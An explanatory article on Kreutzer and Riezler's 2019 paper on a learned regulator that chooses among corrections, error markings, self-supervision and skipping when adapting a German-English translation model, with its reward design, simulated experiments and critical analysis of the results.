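# Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning: Kreutzer and Riezler on choosing human feedback by its cost

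## The question the paper asks and where it came from

Self-regulated interactive sequence-to-sequence learning is a method for improving a machine translation system with human help. A second neural network chooses what kind of help to request for each sentence. Julia Kreutzer and Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University proposed the method in a paper of the same name, published in July 2019 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Florence.

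Kreutzer and Riezler have in mind a translator who uses a general-purpose translation system for one kind of text and wants the system to adapt to it. One German sentence in their data is about a woman who gets a twenty out of her purse for a man. The system translated it as "It attacks their wallets and gives him a twist." The translator can retype this, which takes the most work but gives the system a complete answer to learn from. She can click on the few words that are right, which takes less work but teaches the system less. Or she can leave the translation alone, in which case the system either trains on its own output or skips the sentence. The effort and benefit depend on both her choice and the sentence.

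Kreutzer and Riezler trained a second network, the regulator, to pick a feedback type for every sentence. They rewarded it for how much the translation model (the learner) improved per unit of human effort. They used existing translations to simulate both the human feedback and the effort of giving it, so no translator took part in the experiments.

### Translation models and their scores

A sequence-to-sequence model turns one sequence of symbols into another, usually of a different length. Translation is the standard case, but question answering fits the same mould. One half of the model, the encoder, reads the source sentence and represents it as lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the decoder gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 in this case), given the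 source $x$ and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of length $T$ is the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

All these probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually written $\theta$.

The training material is parallel text, which pairs source sentences with existing human translations, called reference translations. In her doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, Kreutzer (2020) points out that large collections exist for parliamentary debates, news commentary and patents, which may not be what users want to translate. The usual remedy is domain adaptation, in which a model trained on general text is trained further on a smaller amount of text from the new domain. This can help a lot. In one of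 Kreutzer's experiments, a general German-to-English model scored 27.0 on transcripts of TED talks, and 34.3 after further training on about 153,000 translated sentences from such talks.

Those figures are BLEU scores. BLEU measures what share of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply it by 100, and higher is better. TER, the translation error rate, is the number of word insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference, so lower is better.

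The reference for the purse sentence is "She reaches into her purse and hands him a 20." Counting the full stop as a word, the output shares four of its ten words with the reference, one of its nine word pairs ("him a"), and no sequence of three or more words. The output's BLEU is therefore zero, which is one reason to compute BLEU over a whole test set rather than sentence by sentence. Its TER is seven edits over eleven words, or about 64%. Both scores also get worse (BLEU falls, TER rises) when a good translation uses different words from the reference. This matters more than usual because Kreutzer and Riezler use the reference as the simulated correction, as the basis for the cost of feedback, and as the standard for measuring improvement.

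### Learning from answers, from rewards and from oneself

In supervised learning, the model receives the right answer, such as a correction or a reference translation, and training raises the probability of that answer's tokens.

In learning from rewards (reinforcement learning), the model produces its own translation, a person or program scores it, and training makes that translation more probable the higher the score is. The score doesn't show what a better translation would have been. When only one output per sentence is rated, researchers call the ratings bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a player sees the payout only of the arm she pulled. This feedback is attractive because many people who could not produce a professional translation can still judge one, but the updates are noisy, so learning is slow.

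Self-training needs no human. It trains the model on its own output as if that output were correct. Kreutzer and Riezler warn that doing this naively makes the model overconfident and causes its output to degenerate, so they use a version with a safeguard.

### What the earlier studies of ratings had found

Kreutzer wrote her doctorate under Riezler between 2016 and 2020, and most of it is about the second of these routes. The first studies simulated ratings by scoring translations against references. Learning from these simulated ratings worked, but learning from real ones was harder.

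Kreutzer, Khadivi, Matusov and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers had given to 69,412 product titles translated from English into Spanish. They asked three bilingual annotators to rate a thousand of the titles again. The annotators barely agreed with one another, and their average ratings had no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). For a packet of bean seeds in three colours, customers gave the translation one star and the annotators gave it 4.66. Customers may have been rating the product, the picture or the whole purchase rather than the translation.

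Training on the star ratings did not improve the model. The thesis reports a BLEU of 28.4 for the starting model and 28.2 after one form of reward learning, whether the ratings were real or shuffled. Ignoring the ratings and training on all the logged translations as if they were references raised BLEU to 32.0, or to 34.5 with a training objective that also used BLEU. Restricting the data to five-star translations was no better than taking a random subset of the same size. Kreutzer concluded that self-training is a baseline to take seriously. That is fair, but the logged translations came from eBay's own system and not from the model in training, so the model was partly learning from a different system.

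One kind of user feedback did work at eBay. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team rewarded the words in the title that matched the query. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% to 68%. Nobody had to rate anything, and the feedback applied to single words instead of whole titles. Kreutzer later cited this success as one reason for studying word-level error markings.

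The trouble at eBay could have come from using ratings as feedback or from careless raters. To find out which, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tried again under better conditions, with university students who knew German and English well. Sixteen of them rated 800 translations on a five-point scale. Another fourteen saw the same translations in pairs and said which they preferred, if either.

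The study gives little support to the common expectation that comparing pairs is easier than scoring items, and therefore more consistent. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.23 for the five-point scale and 0.24 for pairs. Correcting for each rater's tendency to score high or low raised the five-point figure to 0.28, and no such correction exists for pairs. Raters who saw the same item twice were more consistent with themselves on pairs (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant.

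The team then trained a model to predict the ratings and used its predictions as rewards for the translation system. BLEU on TED talks rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with five-point ratings and to 27.8 with pairwise ratings. The abstract attributes the first gain, of over 1 BLEU, to feedback on 800 translations, but the thesis reports that Kreutzer also mixed in 90,000 other translations, scored against references, to stop the rating predictor from overfitting. She drew training examples from that pool 80% of the time and reports no run on the pool alone, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the 800 ratings. The gain is also small compared with that from reference translations, which brought the score to 34.3 on the same test. Dropping the least consistent raters roughly doubled the agreement among the rest but did not improve the translations.

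In each of these studies, the researchers fixed the feedback type in advance and found out afterwards whether it was a good choice. The results depended on the raters, the interface and the text. Supervised learning often beat reward learning even with little or noisy data, and self-training required no human effort. In the seventh chapter of the thesis, which reworks the 2019 paper, Kreutzer therefore hands the choice of feedback from the interface designer to a learned module, the regulator. A user study of error markings comes earlier in the thesis, but it was published in 2020, so Kreutzer and Riezler had to assume in the 2019 paper how much effort markings take.

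### The idea of self-regulation

The name "self-regulated" comes from research on how people learn. Panadero (2017), in *A Review of Self-regulated Learning*, calls self-regulated learning an umbrella term that covers thinking, monitoring one's own thinking, behaviour, motivation and emotion, and compares six models of it. There is evidence that teaching it works. Hattie and Donoghue (2016), in *Learning strategies*, cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies of such teaching with an average effect size of 0.46.

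Kreutzer and Riezler borrow one small part of this, the observation that good students know when to seek help and what kind. Educational researchers have studied help-seeking on its own. *How Does Prior Knowledge Influence Learning Engagement?* reviews research that distinguishes students who ask for hints and explanations, those who ask for the answer, and those who struggle without asking. In those studies, asking for hints is associated with higher achievement, and the other two habits with lower achievement.

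In translation, error markings resemble hints and corrections resemble answers, but the reason to prefer a hint is different. A student who copies an answer may learn nothing from it, whereas a full correction is normally the richest training signal available to a translation model. The reason to prefer a marking is that it takes the teacher less effort. The regulator therefore has to weigh how much the model learns from feedback against the effort of giving it, and the educational literature contributes the question more than the method.

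### What was missing before

Machine learning already had methods for spending human effort selectively. The best known is active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which inputs people label, usually those the model is least certain about. According to Kreutzer and Riezler, the active learning methods closest to theirs could only have an input fully labelled or leave it out, worked to a budget set beforehand, and ignored the cost of each label. This description covers only the particular papers they discuss, not the whole field, and elsewhere they cite a 2008 paper by Settles, Craven and Friedland called *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*.

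Active reinforcement learning carries the same thought over to rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward simply arrives after each action. Krueger, Leike, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, start from cases where somebody has to pay for it, such as a clinical trial in which the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring the outcome takes an expensive test. Their agent therefore chooses when to observe the reward. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, put the rule in a line: the agent sees reward information only if it pays a cost. (The idea is still in use; *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) cites it.)

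Kreutzer and Riezler adopt this framework and describe their own problem as active reinforcement learning with dynamic costs. They found the original lacking because it assumed a fixed cost for each action in every round, whereas the cost of correcting a translation depends on how long it is and how much is wrong with it. The original also let the learner request only one kind of feedback, an observation of the reward, but a translator can offer several kinds of help.

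Other researchers had combined different kinds of supervision in methods that lie between imitating a teacher and learning from rewards. According to Kreutzer and Riezler, these methods mixed the signals on a fixed schedule rather than learning how to mix them. Simulation studies of interactive translation had successfully used corrections, error markings and quality judgements, but none learned a policy for choosing among these types of feedback.

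The regulator in the 2019 paper has at most four options:

- Correction (FULL): a person supplies the whole corrected output. A reference translation stands in for it in the experiments.
- Error marking (WEAK): a person marks which words of the output are right or wrong, without rewriting anything.
- Self-supervision (SELF): the learner trains on its own earlier output, with no human help.
- Skipping (NONE): the sentence contributes nothing to the update.

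The regulator's options do not include ratings of whole sentences. Weak supervision in the paper means marks on single words. The introduction describes it as "positive or negative rewards for student predictions", which is easy to misread as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a translation, especially because Kreutzer and Riezler had recently worked on ratings. They mention pairwise comparisons and rankings of outputs only in their conclusion, as feedback that a later version could add. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a regulator would ever choose a star rating, given the human effort it takes.

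## How the system chooses feedback and learns from it

Training starts from a learner that already knows German-to-English translation in general, from about 5.9 million sentence pairs. Kreutzer and Riezler then adapt it to TED talks with a loop they call Algorithm 1, which works through the new sentences in mini-batches of 32. One round goes as follows:

1. The system takes a German sentence $x_i$ and the learner's draft translation of it, $\hat{y}_i$.
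2. The regulator picks a feedback type $s_i$.
3. The translator gives that feedback, at a cost $c_i$.
4. Once 32 sentences have gone through steps 1 to 3, the learner makes one update from all their feedback.
5. The system measures how much the learner's score on held-out sentences has changed. This change is the improvement, $\Delta$.
6. The regulator makes one update, using $\Delta$ and the 32 costs.

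The loop ends when the sentences run out or the translator stops. The regulator chooses feedback for each sentence, but its choices are evaluated only once per batch, which matters a great deal.

### Picking a feedback type

The regulator's weights, $\phi$, are separate from the learner's weights, $\theta$. It consists of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence item by item and carry a running summary forward. A lower LSTM reads the German sentence and the English draft separately and turns each into a list of numbers. An upper LSTM moves through the batch sentence by sentence, combining the two lists with the probabilities from its previous choice to score each available feedback type. The system converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a type at random. A type with a probability of 0.1 still comes up about once in ten sentences, so the regulator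 keeps trying options it currently rates low.

The regulator must choose the type of feedback before its cost is known. It has no access to the reference, so it can only estimate from the source and the draft how much work a correction would take. It also gets no direct measure of the learner's confidence in the draft. In *Learning how to Active Learn*, Fang, Li and Cohn (2017) trained a similar network to decide which sentences people should label for a name-recognition task, but they gave that network the model's predicted probabilities and an overall confidence score.

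### The feedback and its cost

In the experiments a program compares the draft with the reference and derives both the feedback and its cost. The costs follow the keystroke mouse-action ratio, a common measure of effort in interactive translation. *NMT-Keras* (2018), a paper on a translation toolkit, defines this ratio as the keystrokes and mouse actions needed to reach the desired sentence, divided by the number of characters in that sentence. Kreutzer and Riezler use a similar count but don't divide by length:

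- A correction costs the number of character edits between the draft and the reference.
- An error marking costs one click per marked word.
- Self-supervision and skipping cost nothing.

A click therefore costs as much as one edited character.

The program marks words by a method from Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov's *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). It finds the longest run of words that the draft and the reference share and marks that run as correct. If several runs tie for longest, Kreutzer and Riezler mark them all. In one of their examples, about a father who embraces his daughter and bursts into tears, the draft shares three runs of three words with the reference ("her father saw", "and saw who" and "his arms around"), which makes nine clicks. The draft and the reference also share "full girl" and "and broke", but those runs are shorter, so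 the program leaves them unmarked. A human translator would probably have marked them too.

Under these definitions, the cost of correcting a draft falls as the draft improves, while the cost of marking it rises. A perfect draft of twenty words needs no corrections but takes twenty clicks to mark, because marking means clicking on the correct words. The draft about the purse, which is nearly all wrong, would take only two clicks, for "him a". In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) later had real annotators click on the wrong words instead, so a perfect draft needs no clicks. They also found simulated markings too harsh. In one case, the simulation marked a valid German translation of "Hazara population" as wrong because the reference worded it differently.

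### The learner's update

Each feedback type supplies a target translation $y$ and a weight $f_t$ for each of its tokens. A single formula for the gradient covers all four:

$$g_\theta = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta^{drop}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$, and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction to move the learner's weights to make token $y_t$ more probable. The minus sign appears because training moves against the gradient. The superscript *drop* is the amount of attention dropout, explained below.

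| Feedback type | Target | Weight of each token | Attention dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction (FULL) | corrected translation | 1 | none |
| Error marking (WEAK) | draft | 1 if marked correct, otherwise 0 | none |
| Self-supervision (SELF) | draft | 1 | yes |
| Skipping (NONE) | draft | 0 | none |

The system averages the 32 gradients and takes one step. It learns from a correction by ordinary supervised training. It learns from markings in the same way, but uses the draft as the target and leaves the unmarked words out of the loss. Apart from the dropout, self-supervision is equivalent to marking every word in the draft as correct, and skipping is equivalent to marking none of them as correct.

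The learner ignores a wrong word, which has a weight of zero, rather than learning to avoid it. The wrong word also remains in the context of the words after it, so the learner is still trained to produce "his arms around" after "he swallowed". This seems to do little harm. When Petrushkov and colleagues replaced the unmarked words with random ones, translation quality fell only slightly. Wrong marks reduced quality more. On English-to-Spanish product texts, their model scored 32.7 BLEU at the start, 35.6 after self-training and 38.8 after training on simulated markings. The score with markings fell to 37.2 when a quarter of the marked words were wrong, and to 35.6 when half were wrong, no better than self-training. The markings in the 2019 experiments contain no careless errors of this kind.

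Training can also lower the probability of wrong words. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler gave correct words a weight of 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5, and preferred this to weights of 1 and 0. The difference was small, with Kreutzer's thesis reporting a BLEU of 24.6 against 24.4. She didn't tune the weights in the regulator experiments, and doing so probably wouldn't have changed much.

### How a model can learn from its own output

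It isn't obvious that a model can learn anything from self-supervision. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Sequence Modeling with Cross-View Training*, call ordinary self-training "somewhat tautological", since the model already makes the predictions it trains on. They instead train a handicapped part of the model to imitate the full model. For translation, they added decoders that shared most of their weights with the main one. One had a random fraction of its attention weights set to zero. (Attention is how a decoder draws on particular source words as it writes each word of the translation.) Whatever the handicapped decoder learned also improved the weights it shared with the main decoder. Using unlabelled text, this method raised BLEU on English-to-Vietnamese translation from 28.9 to 29.6.

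Instead of using extra decoders, Kreutzer and Riezler restrict the learner's own decoder. The model drafts a translation with its attention intact, then is trained to produce the same translation with part of the attention missing, and so from less information. According to Kreutzer, this makes the model's internal representations more robust.

Dropout provides no information about whether the draft is wrong. If the regulator picks self-supervision for the purse sentence, as one trained regulator did, the learner trains on "It attacks their wallets" with full weight on every word. Clark and colleagues alternated between batches of unlabelled text and batches with correct answers, so their model regularly received outside correction. The 2019 system gets outside information about what is right only from the markings and corrections that the regulator requests.

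As a second safeguard, Kreutzer and Riezler generated all the drafts in advance with the initial model instead of the current learner. Petrushkov and colleagues had done the same. Kreutzer and Riezler found this crucial for stability, since both markings and self-supervision worked well only with fixed drafts. They suspect that a learner training at full weight on its own fresh output overfits and can't recover. That is plausible, because a mistake reinforced by one update would turn up in later drafts, which would then become targets. Fixed drafts avoid this because they come from the initial model and so don't contain the learner's new mistakes.

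But this doesn't fit well with the translator in the paper's scenario, who would still be marking and correcting the original system's output after the learner had improved. If the costs count edits to those same drafts, the cost of corrections also never falls during training.

### The reward

The regulator's reward for choosing feedback type $s_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\Delta}{c_i + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, which Kreutzer and Riezler set to 1. Without it, the formula would divide by zero whenever feedback is free. They also suggest reading $\alpha$ as a basic cost of updating the model at all.

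Kreutzer and Riezler's three sample sentences help show what the formula does. The regulator chose self-supervision for the purse sentence (cost 0), a marking for the sentence about the father (cost 9), and a correction for a sentence about creating images (cost 59). They don't report the rewards, so the calculation below is an illustration, not one of their results. It assumes that the three sentences were in the same batch and that BLEU rose or fell by 0.06.

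| Choice | Cost | Reward if Δ = 0.06 | Reward if Δ = −0.06 | Improvement needed to match self-supervision, α = 1 | The same, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervision | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 1 × | 1 × |
| Error marking | 9 | 0.006 | −0.006 | 10 × | 1.9 × |
| Correction | 59 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 60 × | 6.9 × |

The last two columns treat each sentence as a separate batch. A correction would then have to improve the learner 60 times as much as self-supervision to earn the same reward. When an update makes the learner worse, the reward becomes negative, and the lowest-cost choice gets the heaviest penalty. The regulator receives only a small penalty for a high-cost correction, even if the correction caused the harm.

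Raising $\alpha$ to 10 would reduce the factor of 60 to 6.9, and lowering it to 0.1 would increase it to 591. With a very large $\alpha$, costs would have almost no effect. Although Kreutzer and Riezler introduce $\alpha$ as a small constant for numerical stability, it in effect determines how heavily the system penalizes feedback with a cost relative to free feedback.

This is hard to reconcile with Kreutzer and Riezler's statement that the algorithm adds no hyperparameters (settings that people choose rather than train) beyond the standard ones, such as learning rates, network design and batch size. In a footnote, they explain that values of $\alpha$ other than 1 distort the rewards for self-training too much, which suggests that they considered or tried some. They don't report results for other values or say what an undistorted reward would be. The choice of 1 is defensible because the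 reward for free feedback is then simply $\Delta$, but the meaning of 1 depends on the unit of cost. Here it equals one edited character. If someone measured effort in seconds, it would equal one second, and the balance between the options would be different. Someone also has to choose the rate of attention dropout.

### The regulator's update

The regulator learns by policy gradient, the standard way to train a network that makes random choices. For a single sentence, the update moves the regulator's weights in the direction

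$$g_\phi = r_i \cdot \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(s_i \mid x_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

where $q_\phi$ is the probability the regulator gave to the type it chose. A positive reward makes that type more probable for similar inputs, and a negative one makes it less probable, in proportion to the size of the reward. As with bandit feedback, the regulator never finds out what another choice would have earned, so it has to try each type often enough for the averages to show.

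Such updates are noisy. A common remedy is to subtract a running average of past rewards, so that only better-than-usual outcomes reinforce a choice. Kreutzer describes this method earlier in her thesis and found it very effective for training translation models, but the regulator's formula doesn't include it. Whenever BLEU rises, the update reinforces every feedback type chosen in that batch, and low-cost types by far the most.

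The reward counts only the improvement right after the update. Fang and colleagues used the same $\Delta$, but their step-by-step rewards add up to the total improvement over a run because the intermediate scores cancel. Their network also learns to account for later rewards. In the 2019 paper, dividing the rewards by cost means they no longer add up this way, and the regulator is not rewarded for gains that appear only after further updates. Kreutzer and Riezler intended this preference for immediate gains, because people giving feedback want to see the system improve soon. However, a regulator trained this way may pass over feedback that improves the system slowly.

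### Thirty-two sentences, one score

For a whole mini-batch, the update becomes

$$g_\phi = \frac{\Delta}{32} \sum_{i=1}^{32} \frac{u_i}{c_i + \alpha}$$

where $u_i$ is the direction that makes choice $s_i$ more probable, as in the formula for a single sentence. $\Delta$ now stands outside the sum, because there is only one measurement for all 32 sentences. Within a batch, the rewards therefore differ only by cost. A correction that taught the learner a lot and one that taught it nothing earn the same if they took the same number of edits. Skipping a sentence earns exactly as much as self-supervision, since both are free. The regulator can find out which type teaches more only by comparing batches, for example if BLEU tends to rise further after batches with more corrections in them.

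That comparison is weak, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that the contributions of the 32 sentences add up, and that the regulator uses self-supervision for 31 of them, each contributing one unit of improvement. If it also uses self-supervision for the last sentence, the reward for that choice is 32/1 = 32. If it skips the last sentence, the reward is still 31, although that sentence contributes nothing. If it asks for a correction that costs 59 and contributes 60 units, the reward is (31 + 60)/60, or about 1.5. The correction contributes 60 times as much as self-supervision and would earn the same reward if the sentence were judged on its own, but here it earns about a twentieth as much. To earn the same reward in this batch, it would have to contribute 1,889 units.

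Real contributions don't add up so neatly, but the calculation suggests that sharing one score makes the regulator favour low-cost feedback much more strongly than the reward formula alone would. Kreutzer and Riezler recognise the credit problem, though not this consequence. To reduce the problem, they halved the batch size from the 64 used in pre-training to 32, but they couldn't go down to single sentences because the learner trains more stably on batches. In her thesis, Kreutzer blames the problem for the regulator's failure to tailor its choices to individual sentences. The paper leaves assigning credit within a batch to future work.

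### Costs that the formula leaves out

The cost $c$ covers only the translator's effort on the training sentences, not the learner's computation, as Kreutzer and Riezler acknowledge. They suggest that the regulators' strong preference for the lowest-cost option may come partly from underestimating the cost of self-training and overestimating that of corrections. The constant $\alpha$ doesn't fix this, because it is the same for every feedback type, including skipping, which requires almost no computation.

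Much of the computation goes into measuring $\Delta$. The TED development set has 2,385 sentences, so if the learner translates all of them after every batch of 32, it translates about 75 development sentences for each training sentence. Kreutzer and Riezler mention this overhead and point out that the same scores can also be used to decide when to stop training.

The omission of the human work behind those 2,385 sentences is more serious. Each sentence needs a reference translation from the new domain, and a translator who wants to adapt a system to her own texts may not have any. Kreutzer and Riezler say that people could judge the improvement instead, but they would have to do so after every batch. Haußmann, Hamprecht and Kandemir (2019) had the same problem in *Deep Active Learning with Adaptive Acquisition*, where they trained a network to choose which images people should label. In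 preliminary experiments, the labels they had set aside for computing rewards were consistently more useful as training data. They gave up the held-out set and based the reward mainly on how much the update raised the model's probability for the label it had just received. This reward wouldn't carry over directly to the regulator, because self-supervision provides no new human answer to compare with the model's output.

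However, the regulator needs $\Delta$ only while it is learning. If a trained regulator also works on other kinds of text without further updates, one set of references could serve many later adaptations, and the effort of producing them would matter less.

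## What the simulated experiments showed

Kreutzer and Riezler trained their regulators on TED talks and then tested them on literary books without further training. They asked what strategies the regulators would learn, whether those would carry over to a new kind of text, and how they compared with active learning. They call the work a pilot study. In a simulation they could compute cost and improvement exactly, whereas real feedback varies between translators, between sentences and over time.

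The learner began with general training on 5.9 million German-English sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition, and scored 29.08 BLEU on its test set. Kreutzer and Riezler then adapted the learner in a single pass over 206,112 sentence pairs from TED talks, using the English reference translations to simulate human feedback.

Kreutzer and Riezler compared six learners. Three used the same feedback type for every sentence: corrections (FULL), error markings (WEAK) or self-supervision (SELF). The other three used a regulator to choose the feedback for each sentence. Reg2 chose between corrections and markings, Reg3 could also choose self-supervision, and Reg4 could also skip a sentence. They ran each learner three times, with the sentences in a different order each time. They then took the version of each learner that did best on the development set and scored it on 1,138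 test sentences.

### Half the gain for a twenty-third of the effort

| Training | Test BLEU | Test TER | Development BLEU | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 24.84 | 62.42 | 28.28 | – |
| FULL | 25.60 ± 0.02 | 61.86 | 28.93 | 417,000 |
| WEAK | 25.10 ± 0.09 | 62.12 | 28.65 | 32,000 |
| SELF | 25.33 ± 0.06 | 61.96 | 28.58 | 0 |
| Reg2 | 25.27 ± 0.09 | 61.91 | 28.66 | 88,000 |
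| Reg3 | 25.23 ± 0.09 | 62.07 | 28.61 | 18,000 |
| Reg4 | 25.23 ± 0.05 | 62.02 | 28.57 | 68,000 |

Effort is in edited characters plus clicks, and the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs.

Kreutzer and Riezler report that self-regulation cut costs by up to a factor of 23. That figure compares Reg3's 18,000 with FULL's 417,000. Reg3 gained 0.39 BLEU over the baseline and FULL gained 0.76, so Reg3 got about half the improvement for a twenty-third of the effort. (The paper's text puts FULL's gain at 0.6, which is closer to the 0.65 it gained on the development set.)

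Because Reg3 ended up worse than FULL, the factor of 23 overstates the saving for equal quality. Kreutzer and Riezler report that, on the training curves, the regulators stay ahead of FULL until the cumulative cost reaches somewhere between 80,000 (for Reg4) and 120,000 (for Reg2). If Reg3 lies between the two, FULL needed roughly four to seven times Reg3's effort to reach the same development score, which is still a large saving. Reg2 and Reg4 saved much less, since they had already used 88,000 and 68,000 by their best points.

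The 417,000 edits presumably cover only the sentences up to FULL's best point. They can't cover all the TED sentences, because that would be about two edits per sentence, and the correction in the paper's example took 59. The published curves run for about 600 batches, or 19,000 sentences.

All the gains are small. Adaptation added 7.3 BLEU in Kreutzer's earlier TED experiment, though with a different model and much more training on references. FULL gained only about 0.8 here, so half of its gain is about 0.4. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared BLEU differences with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems differed by 0.27 BLEU, the score was no better than chance at predicting which one people preferred. At 0.78, about the size of FULL's gain, it matched human preference 60% of the time. These thresholds are probably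 too pessimistic here, because Kocmi and colleagues also found BLEU much more reliable for comparing a system with an improved version of itself than for comparing unrelated systems. Even so, a translator might not notice a gain of 0.4.

### The strength of self-supervision

Self-supervision alone (SELF) scored 25.33 BLEU on the test set, slightly higher than any regulator, and achieved nearly two thirds of FULL's gain without human help. Of the regulators, only Reg2 did better on TER, by 0.05. The BLEU differences between SELF and the regulators, 0.06 to 0.10, are about as large as the standard deviations, so three runs can't establish that SELF is better. But they also show no benefit from the human effort the regulators used. Going by these scores, a translator has no reason to use a regulator instead of letting the learner train on its own output.

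Reg2 and Reg3 beat SELF by 0.08 and 0.03 BLEU on the development set, but not on the test set. The test set is the fairer comparison because the development set also supplied the regulators' reward, while SELF used it only to decide when to stop.

Human corrections brought gains that self-supervision could not. FULL finished 0.27 BLEU above SELF, a difference several times the spread between runs. The regulators selected too few corrections to get this benefit. Kreutzer and Riezler explain that the regulators missed long-term improvement by favoring immediate gains that took little human effort.

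Kreutzer and Riezler were surprised by how well self-supervision worked, and recommend it as a way to adapt a system to a new domain that needs little human effort. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (2019), He, Gu and colleagues examined why such training works. They trained an English-to-German model on only 100,000 sentence pairs, and it reached a BLEU score of 15.6. Training it further on its own translations of several million more English sentences raised the score to 16.5. Without dropout in the second step, the score rose only to 15.8, so most of the gain came from dropout.

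He and colleagues suggest that the noise forces a model to give similar outputs for similar inputs. They tested this by training a small model to add two numbers. When it got one sum wrong and the neighbouring sums right, self-training tended to pull the wrong answer towards the right ones, though it also made some right answers worse. The learner may have done something similar with the TED talks, extending what it already did well to sentences it did badly. He and colleagues' model improved further, to 17.5, when they trained it again on the original human translations after self-training. This gives some support for combining free feedback with human feedback, as the regulator is meant to do.

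### What the regulators learned to do

After trying out the options for about the first hundred batches, Reg3 chose self-supervision for most sentences and requested markings and corrections at a fairly constant rate. The other regulators also mostly chose whichever of their options required the least human effort. For Reg4 this was skipping, which, like self-supervision, requires none. Reg4 skipped most sentences but still used nearly four times as much human effort as Reg3, probably because a learner that skips most of its training data takes longer to reach its best score, and the occasional markings and corrections add up in the meantime.

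Kreutzer and Riezler wanted to know whether Reg3 took the sentence into account when it chose. They compared it with an ε-greedy rule, a standard method for gamblers' problems of the one-armed-bandit kind. The rule keeps the average reward that each feedback type has earned so far:

$$Q(s) = \frac{\text{sum of rewards earned by type } s}{\text{number of times type } s \text{ was chosen}}$$

The ε-greedy rule picks the feedback type with the highest average reward with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. It ignores both the sentence and the draft translation. Kreutzer and Riezler tried five values of ε between 0.1 and 0.9. With ε at 0.1, BLEU rose steeply at first but levelled off at too low a score. With high values, it rose slowly because the rule kept choosing feedback that took more human effort. The best value was 0.25, at which the rule picks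 the type with the highest average for three sentences out of four, on average. Its curve was very similar to Reg3's.

Kreutzer and Riezler conclude that the regulator seems to fill each batch with feedback types in certain proportions, based on the past rewards for each type, rather than choosing by the difficulty of each sentence. They connect this with the batch updates, which give the regulator one measurement of improvement for 32 choices. They also see this as an advantage, since Reg3 found good proportions in a single run, without the manual tuning that ε requires.

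The evidence is indirect, because two strategies can produce the same curve of BLEU against cost and still pick different sentences to correct. A more direct test would be to shuffle the regulator's decisions among the 32 sentences of each batch and see whether the learner did worse. But the paper's three sample decisions, from randomly selected sentences, fit Kreutzer and Riezler's reading. Reg3 chose self-supervision for the purse sentence, although its draft was very poor. It chose a correction of 59 character edits for the sentence about creating images, although that draft was already a good translation and differed from the reference mostly in wording. A regulator that had learned when help is needed would probably have made the opposite choices.

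This weakens the paper's main claim. The abstract presents self-regulation as a way to "decide when to ask for which kind of feedback", but in the experiments the regulator learned how often to ask for each kind. It asked for help on about a quarter of the inputs regardless of what they were, unlike the good student in the educational literature, who knows when she needs help. Learning these frequencies during training saves some tuning, but a fixed rule with no neural network did about as well.

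Kreutzer and Riezler cite Peris and Casacuberta (2018), *Active Learning for Interactive Neural Machine Translation of Data Streams*, in support of their reading. They summarise it as finding that the choice of sentences matters less than the ratio in which feedback types are mixed. However, Peris and Casacuberta had only one feedback type. Their system sent some sentences to a simulated translator for interactive correction and learned from the results. It translated the rest without learning from them. The ratio in their work is therefore the share of sentences that the translator corrects. That share may well matter more than which sentences are corrected, but this gives little guidance on how to mix corrections with markings and self-supervision.

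### Moving to literary books

For the second experiment, Kreutzer and Riezler took each regulator from its best run and stopped training it. They reset the learner to its general-purpose state and made one pass over 46,770 sentence pairs from literary books, with the regulator choosing the feedback. They ran each method only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The last column below divides the reported cost by the number of sentences.

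| Training | Test BLEU | Test TER | Reported cost | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 14.19 | 79.81 | – | – |
| FULL | 14.87 | 79.12 | 1 billion | 21,400 |
| WEAK | 14.74 | 78.14 | 93 million | 2,000 |
| SELF | 14.73 | 78.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Reg2 | 15.00 | 78.21 | 142 million | 3,000 |
| Reg3 | 14.80 | 78.70 | 41 million | 880 |
| Reg4 | 14.80 | 79.02 | 57 million | 1,200 |

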